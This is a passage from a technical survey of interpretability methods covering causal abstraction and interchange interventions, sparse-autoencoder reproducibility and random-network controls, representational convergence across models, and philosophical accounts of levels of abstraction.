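*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea from the theory of causal models to networks that process language. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended it into a common framework for activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods. The framework's weaknesses therefore matter for much of interpretability.

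### Adding three numbers

The 2021 paper explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Testing this requires a map that specifies which activations store S.

On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and answers 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Setting S to 9 while running the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The matching change in the network is an activation patch, which copies the activations assigned to S from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The network should then also answer 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The input that receives the new values is the base, and the one that supplies them is the source.

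In general, let τ be the map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input x and every change i to the mapped activations,

τ(network on x, after i) = algorithm on τ(x), after τ(i)

One successful swap proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source whose numbers differ from the base by unequal amounts tells more:

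| What the swapped activations contain | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even when the answer is 13, the activations may contain either the sum a + b or the separate values of a and b, which the network adds later.

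Researchers run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can have a low IIA even if it never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but it disagrees with the algorithm on six of the 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources and two variables), so its IIA is 81.25%.

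### Learning which directions hold a variable

Early work assigned each variable to a group of neurons and searched through the possible groups. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed why this can fail, using another small network that checks whether two inputs p and q are both true (1) or not (0). Its two neurons compute

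h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose h₁ stands for p. The base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1, so swapping in the source's p should change the answer to "true". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54. The swap fails because each neuron mixes p and q. After a rotation of the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap works.

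Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Let R be a table whose k rows are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions that are supposed to hold the variable. The swap changes the base activation h to

h′ = h + RᵀR(h_source − h)

This replaces the part of h along those k directions with the source's part and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers usually choose k by hand. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed a version that learns k and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

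In the first test, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify whether two pairs of objects either both contain matching objects or both don't. The hypothetical algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the first layer, the search found directions with an IIA of up to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. No assignment to whole neurons exceeded 73%.

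They then tested whether these directions encoded the relation itself or only the objects, the same ambiguity as between a + b and its parts. They used a second rotation to look for the first object's identity within the directions for "the first pair matches". It scored 51%, so the network had computed the relation and left the objects out of these directions.

BERT, a language model, gave a different result when fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 100%. But the part for entailment split into one representation for each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so BERT had apparently stored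 the two words side by side at that point. A perfect IIA for the entailment variable therefore does not show that a model represents the entailment relation. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the maps.

### How GPT-2 adds

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number experiment on a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 without mistakes. In each layer, they searched for 256 dimensions that might hold one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

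Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers (a, b and c) separately, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11 they could locate only the total. In between, a + b matched the model's computation better than a + c or b + c, which makes sense because a model that reads from left to right has no access to c while it processes b. But a + b was only partly accurate in these layers, and the model moved gradually from the separate numbers to the total.

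The total had perfect IIA in every layer, including those where the model had not begun to add, because swapping all three numbers makes the model give the source's answer, just as swapping their total does. Swaps therefore cannot refute an algorithm with no intermediate steps.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and they combined several algorithms into one that chooses by input. A combined algorithm can always score higher by leaving more inputs to the version without intermediate steps, but it then explains less. Reports of IIA should therefore include the share of inputs for which the algorithm uses intermediate steps.

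### When the map does the computing

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any network matches any algorithm that gives the right answers, under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
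- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would make the network produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues argue that language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

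In the adding example, such a map can make the algorithm appear to match even if the network never computes S. Each input produces different activations, so a complex enough map can recognize those from (1, 2, 3), write 3 into a coordinate for S, and use the spare coordinates to record which input it was. After the swap, the S coordinate contains 9 while the spare coordinates still identify (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations, including ones that make the network output 12. The map has then added 9 and 3, and the network has only output the result. The same trick would work for an absurd algorithm that begins by computing a − 7b.

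Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps using reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had made the two comparisons easy to find in the first layer but barely detectable in the third. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier conclusion about where the network makes the comparisons therefore depended on the choice of map. On an untrained network, which can only guess, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%. However, the IIA for an algorithm that only copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because the maps were too small.

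They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right next word is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them. With untrained models of every size, the IIA was 100%. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

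### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed another problem besides complex maps in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it.

Two algorithms that compute different sums first can both have an IIA of 100% on the same network, even with the simplest possible map. Suppose one layer of the adding network holds a, b and c in three separate coordinates, and the next layer adds them all in one step. If the first two coordinates stand for S = a + b, every swap gives the answer that an algorithm predicts when it computes S first and then adds c. If the last two stand for T = b + c, every swap also agrees with an algorithm that computes T first and then adds a.

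Looking for a single direction doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. In this network, swapping the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes a + b to the source's value, and swapping along (0, 1, 1) does the same for b + c. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 9), the network outputs 13 after the first swap and 16 after the second, as the two algorithms predict. Any network that stores two numbers linearly and adds them later contains a direction for their sum before it has added them.

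Whether this makes levels of description any less real is a philosophical question. In practice, it means that a good score for one algorithm is weak evidence until researchers have tested rival algorithms the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) deals with part of the problem by grouping all the alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. That removes harmless duplicates, but S and T would still belong to different classes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate them, the map has to divide the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm.

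Researchers can also use separate evidence to narrow the choice of algorithms before looking for one in the network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first used another analysis to identify the cues behind a model's comparisons, the difference in numbers and the difference in units, and then searched for them in the activations.

### Illusions from swapping a subspace

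A swap can succeed even when the chosen direction plays no part in the network's normal work. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, d, differs between the base and the source, but later layers ignore it. The second, s, can change the answer, but it is 0 for every ordinary input. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0).

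Swapping d alone doesn't change the answer because the network ignores d, and swapping s alone doesn't change it because s is 0 in both the base and the source. But the source lies √2 further than the base along the diagonal between the two coordinates. Swapping that component adds (1, 1) to the base and produces (0, 1), so s becomes 1 and the answer changes. The swap has used a difference in d to change s, which normally stays constant. Such pairs of directions are likely to exist in a space with thousands of dimensions.

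Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a swap of this kind is not necessarily misleading. A network might store a feature along the diagonal even though later layers read only part of it, since a feature need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes between harmful departures from a network's normal activations and harmless ones, which stay in parts that later layers ignore.

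Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that the problem is wider. The network can use the direction that separates the inputs for something else, and the direction that steers the output can be active in normal use. The problem arises because the map connects two directions that the network doesn't connect. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

To produce a false match on purpose, researchers gave Pythia-1B an ungrammatical rule, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, yet a map trained on the rule could make plural verbs more likely by swapping in the gender of another subject. The map had found a direction for gender and tied it to a direction that controls the number of the verb.

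The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In the example above, a rotation can turn a difference of 2 in d into a push of at most 1 in s along any single direction, a limit that doesn't apply to a map that can also stretch and skew. Rotations alone were less effective in the experiments, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasites under stricter conditions.

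The other main case involves a variable that researchers had considered plausible. A standard interpretability benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps a variable for "carry the one". Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. If it has this variable, then replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, which has a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map did.

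Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that the map had not found the model's own carry variable:

- When they moved activations around the two-dimensional plane, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 along the other. In the same test on ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
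- The same difference between sums could also steer the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.
- Deleting the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average.

The last result is suggestive at best, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. But the three results together are strong evidence against this particular map. Llama could still have a carry variable elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

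### Three ways to limit the map

The most common response to these problems is to allow only simple maps. Restricting them to rotations would have prevented the successes with untrained language models. In the 2025 experiments, results with a linear map tracked a Pythia model's performance during training much more closely than results with a nonlinear map did. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance, so each activation it keeps maps to itself and the map needs no training.

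The drawback of a simple map is that it builds in an assumption about how networks store information. If a recurrent network encodes a sequence nonlinearly, as some researchers have found, a linear map will miss that encoding. A negative result may therefore be due to the map rather than the network, and a positive result isn't independent evidence that features are linear. The parasites show that simplicity isn't sufficient either.

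Testing the map on new inputs catches a different fault. In an additional experiment with the sentences about Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training, and the IIA was low because the map had learned something about particular names. This is a serious failure for an account of how a model handles any two people. But held-out examples of the same kind are not always enough. The parasite features worked on them, because the direction for gender separates new sentences as well as old ones. A harder test would use one swap for several tasks, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Similarly, swapping a carry variable should change the model's answer to whether 27 + 64 involves a carry if the variable is genuine and not a parasite that only steers the tens digit.

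The remaining reply is to count how much information the map itself contains, since a shorter map leaves more of the computation to the network. Researchers who worked on probes faced the same difficulty and proposed several measures, including minimum description length, the number of bits needed to write down the probe and then correct its errors. For the adding network, a map that memorized the right answer for each of the 1,000 possible inputs and each of the 19 values of S would need a table of 19,000 answers. At about 4.8 bits each, that is roughly 91,000 bits. A single direction in an activation of 768 numbers, at 16 bits per number, takes about 12,000 bits.

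However, a map that has learned to add also needs far fewer bits than the table. Counting bits therefore detects memorization, but it doesn't rule out a short map that carries out a simple algorithm by itself.

Comparing maps across training gets around part of this difficulty, because the task stays the same and only the network changes. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map had a near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Simpler maps were enough as training went on, which suggests that the network was doing computation that the map previously had to do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favors the linear map, but say they cannot justify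 it formally. Their linear map also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

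## Whether the structure survives a new run, a new model or no training

Sutter and colleagues used untrained networks to show that their most flexible maps could create a match by themselves. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same kind of check. A structure that belongs to the trained network should appear again in a second SAE trained from a different random start, but not in an SAE trained on an untrained network. If the structure reflects something general about language or the world, it should also appear in other models.

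### A second autoencoder on the same activations

An SAE starts training with random weights generated from a number called the seed. Early reports suggested that the seed hardly mattered. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, described its training runs as robust to the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the individual latents of SAEs that received the same activations in the same order and differed only in the seed.

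Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to pair each latent in one SAE with its own partner in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

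For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as SAEs grew larger and rose with longer training.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test, but its cosine similarity with the latent paired with it in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

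A shared seed can also make agreement look better than it is. An earlier study matched SAE latents between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed, and they suspect its positive result depended on this.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent i in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder vector:

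p(i) = (number of SAEs with a decoder vector whose cosine with d(i) is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. This is higher than the 42% above, but the SAEs were smaller, the model was different and the encoder vectors did not have to match. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

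| Type of SAE | Latents active at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK trained with several values of k | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The earlier reports were probably reassuring because they had mostly used SAEs with an L1 penalty. These SAEs are more consistent across runs, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Consistency also doesn't prove that a latent matches the network's own feature. The L1 penalty favors merged latents, such as the one for labradors, so it could produce the same merged latent in every run.

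General latents seem to recur more often than very specific ones. An automatic pipeline described 39% of the unstable latents in terms of substrings, such as a fragment of a word, but only 11% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of descriptions of stable latents and 4% of descriptions of unstable ones. Descriptions of stable latents also mentioned sentence constructions or broad groups of meanings more often, although some stable latents responded to a single word.

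However, this comparison doesn't involve parent and child concepts such as "animal" and "dog". Frequency may also explain part of the difference. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, and a latent that fires more often has more influence on the training loss. Comparing general and specific latents that fire equally often would separate the two explanations.

The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large to compensate for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable ones barely changed the reconstruction and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

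The unstable latents differed between runs, but together they occupied a similar subspace in every SAE, smaller than that of the stable latents. Suppose a network uses a 20-dimensional subspace with no special directions. One SAE might cover it with 20 perpendicular latents and another with a randomly rotated copy of that set. A latent's highest cosine with any latent in the other SAE would typically be about 0.4, so none would count as a match, even though both SAEs cover the same subspace.

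Artificial data supported this explanation. Latents for 80 features with unrelated directions recurred in nearly every run, while latents for 20 features confined to a plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

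Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before its first training step, and with versions that replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

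To score the latents, they showed a language model examples of text on which a latent fired and had it describe the latent. They then marked tokens in new examples and had the language model judge, from the description alone, whether the marks showed where the latent fired. A score of 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

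A random network can score well because it treats the same token consistently. Whenever "papers" appears in a text, the same vector enters the network. The layers scramble it in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a direction for the word. One latent in an untrained Pythia fired on "papers", and its description mentioned written documents. The score measures only whether the description predicts where the latent fires, and this one does. The noise control scores poorly because each token has a different vector every time it appears.

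Two other measures separate trained from random networks better. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy H is 0 for a latent that fires only on "papers" and about 1.4 for one that fires equally on four tokens. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. This supports the idea that later layers respond to more varied text. The comparison also includes an untrained control, which many of the studies of depth lacked.

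High entropy is not a measure of abstraction, however, since it was consistently high in the noise control, where latents fired on unrelated tokens. It is more telling that Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a good description only in the trained models. These latents responded to many different tokens for a reason that someone could put into words.

The other measure is stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions still scored well. Together, these studies suggest that an SAE can reliably find individual words in almost any network, but that broad, repeatable latents require a trained network.

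### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another control keeps the trained network but makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder vectors kept their random starting values, so the SAE could learn only when to use them. In the second, the encoder vectors stayed random. In the third, the decoder vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

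In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents detect concepts such as the topic of a news story, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts without disturbing related ones.

The best results mostly came from the third version, which is less surprising because that version is much less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular to every feature direction, so the rule lets a latent tilt strongly towards a feature of the network.

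The versions with completely frozen parts did worse. In one comparison, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary SAE. In the editing test, they scored about 0.6, against 0.72 to 0.74. But with frozen decoder vectors, single latents still detected concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as in an ordinary SAE of the same sparsity. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance, so the detection test is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's features, while reconstruction and editing have some value as evidence.

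Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the most frequent features and missed the rare ones. This tendency should favor general features, because a general concept is at least as frequent as any specific concept under it. Absorption may work against this tendency in real networks, but it could not occur here because the artificial features varied independently.

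### Comparing the spaces of two models

Two models may have different numbers of dimensions, and no dimension of one corresponds to a particular dimension of the other, so researchers usually compare how each model arranges the same items. For an image model and a language model, the items can be photographs paired with their captions.

One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbors. For each photograph, a researcher finds the k photographs whose activations are closest to it in the image model. For its caption, they find the k closest captions in the language model. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of item numbers found for pair i, the score for n pairs is

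overlap = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, a score of 0.15 means an average of 1.5 of the ten neighbors agree. Two unrelated models would agree on a fraction k/(n − 1) of the neighbors, or about 0.1 of the ten.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances at once. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average activation and fills a table K with the inner product of every pair of photographs. A second table L does the same for the captions. The score is the cosine between the tables:

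CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²)

It is 1 if the two models arrange the items in the same way, apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

CKA can be high for models with nothing in common. Each table has large values on its diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and these line up whatever the models represent. If the activations are random, with equal variance in each of d dimensions, the expected score for n items is roughly d/(d + n). For 1,024 items, this is about 0.33 with 512 dimensions and 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations vary less evenly across dimensions, so the effect is usually smaller, but wider models still tend to get higher scores.

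### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Their main evidence was that, as image models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues treat images and texts as different views of one world, so models trained on either could end up with similar representations of it. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality, but the hypothesis is an empirical claim that researchers can test.

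The measured agreement is well above chance but far from complete. On the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a score of 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, the highest among the language models it tested. A model with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184. It had learned to predict representations instead of the next word, using the texts accompanying 940 million web images. Agreement therefore depends on the training method and the kind of text as well as on model size, since text written to accompany images presumably describes much of what the images show.

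Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which size alone can raise the scores. One is the effect of width on CKA described above. The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

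Their correction uses shuffled pairs:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has the wrong one, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 200, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

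If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is only about 0.07. If τ is 0.05, it is 0.26.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. The corrected CKA result is still some evidence of convergence, but far weaker than the uncorrected one.

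Better models thus agree more about which items are neighbors, but Gröger and colleagues found no corresponding agreement about how far apart the neighbors are. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models. They propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on neighborhoods. The original claim about distances has therefore held up less well than the weaker claim about neighbors.

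### How local the agreement is

The measured overlap between an image model's and a language model's nearest neighbors falls substantially as the collection grows from about a thousand pairs to millions. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest to a car may just be the other cars. In Koepke's (2026) example of a much larger collection, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model in any pose. Each model's neighbors are closer matches than before, but the two sets no longer match each other.

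This is compatible with the finding that local structure survives. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, a fairly broad group, while ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%. Image and language models may agree on broad groups, such as cars, and disagree about finer distinctions within them. Measuring overlap with k set to 1% of the collection, and then to smaller fractions, would show at what level of detail the agreement stops.

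Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that more capable language models, including newer ones, still align better with image models, provided the captions are clean and informative. The agreement between separately trained image and language models could exceed that of models trained to match images with text. But it remained well below the agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two image models, so much of what each model represents lies outside the structure that image and language models share.

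### Matching single concepts between models

Neighborhood scores show that models arrange items similarly, but not which concepts they share. Sawmya and colleagues tried to follow particular latents across ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the largest model. They then rotated each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible, and ran the same SAE on the result.

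Fewer than 5% of the labeled concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the jump as marking the size a model needs to store such concepts. But they fitted the rotation on the same 26,074 texts they tested it on, and a rotation has more freedom in wider models. Their SAE also let only one latent fire for each text, so if a small model's rotated activations were slightly off-center, the same few latents could fire every time. Applying the procedure to an untrained model with 410 million parameters would show how much of the jump comes from the method.

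Comparing the directions between items is less demanding than comparing their positions, because two models could agree on the direction from "man" to "woman" even if they placed both words differently. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares these directions across separately trained models and uses the shared ones to transfer information between models.

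### What this means for hierarchies

Findings about neighborhoods and subspaces seem fairly robust because they do not depend on the particular directions one SAE learns. The fractal pattern of belief states, which appears in both transformers and recurrent networks, also seems fairly robust. The exact list of latents an SAE learns is much less reliable, especially for large TopK SAEs. Interpretability scores and uncorrected CKA depend so much on the method that a high value means little without a control.

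A hierarchy of latents is more fragile than a list, because a link can recur only if both its parent and its child do. If every latent had a 75% chance of recurring, independently of the others, there would be a 56% chance that both ends of a link recurred, and a 42% chance that all three latents in a chain from "animal" to "dog" to "labrador" did. At 30%, the figure for Llama 3 8B, 9% of the links would have both ends. Real parents and children probably don't recur independently, so the true figures could be higher.

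None of these seed studies tested the links themselves. Researchers could train two Tree SAEs from different seeds, match their latents and count how many parent-child pairs appear in both. Repeating the count on a randomly initialized network would show how many of those pairs come from the words in the text and the design of the SAE.

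## What philosophical claims the findings can support

People can disagree about what a pattern is evidence for even after it has passed its controls, held up under interventions and reappeared in new training runs. Researchers and philosophers have drawn three larger conclusions from such findings: that the levels are real features of a network, that abstract features amount to concepts or understanding, and that structure inside networks mirrors the structure of the world. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a network could have real levels and understand nothing, or mirror the world in a form that has no levels.

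### Three accounts of what a level is

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that explaining a system that processes information means answering three separate questions, each at its own level. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. Marr's computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, which here is addition with a remainder. The algorithmic level covers representations and steps. This network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, here a chip that multiplies matrices. Researchers already know almost everything about neural networks at the implementation level, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025)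 point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they lack the algorithm.

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes Carl Craver, use "level" for parts within wholes. A neuron's firing is one activity within a brain circuit, and the opening and closing of ion channels produces that firing. Williams and colleagues apply this account to neural networks and stress that no level is more real than another. Asking how a component works means asking for the mechanism one level down. The car unit in InceptionV1 fits this account well because the units for windows, wheels and car bodies are working parts of the circuit that detects cars.

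General and specific concepts fit badly with levels in the mechanists' sense, where things at a lower level are working parts of things at a higher one. A feature for labradors is not a working part of a feature for dogs, and "Japan" is not a component that produces "Asia". Evidence that networks build complex features from simple ones therefore supports levels in this sense, but evidence about WordNet categories does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish how general a feature's meaning is from whether an explanation concerns single features or the circuits they form.

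Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, treats a level of abstraction as a choice of description, defined by the set of variables, or observables, that the description tracks. A wine taster tracks color and smell, a buyer tracks region and price, and someone stocking a cellar tracks how long the wine will keep. None of these lists is the true one, but each suits some purposes better than others. The describer chooses the variables, but the facts determine which statements about them are true. On this view, we can ask whether statements made at a level are true and whether the level suits the purpose, but it makes no sense to ask whether the level itself is real.

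### Dennett's test for a real pattern

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes a position between realism, the view that people really have beliefs, and the view that talk of beliefs is just a handy way to predict what people will do. He compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Other points can be defined just as precisely but are useless, such as the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost.

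He then gives a more exact test, using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form neat vertical bars, a sender can transmit a short instruction for drawing the bars instead. If noise has flipped some dots, the sender adds a list of exceptions. With an efficient code, the list for a share q of flipped dots takes about

900 · H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

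Specifying which of the 900 dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1% are wrong, 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 at 50%, where describing the bars no longer saves anything. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the complete list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description. The same dots regrouped into a string of hexadecimal digits would look random to a person, but the pattern would still be there.

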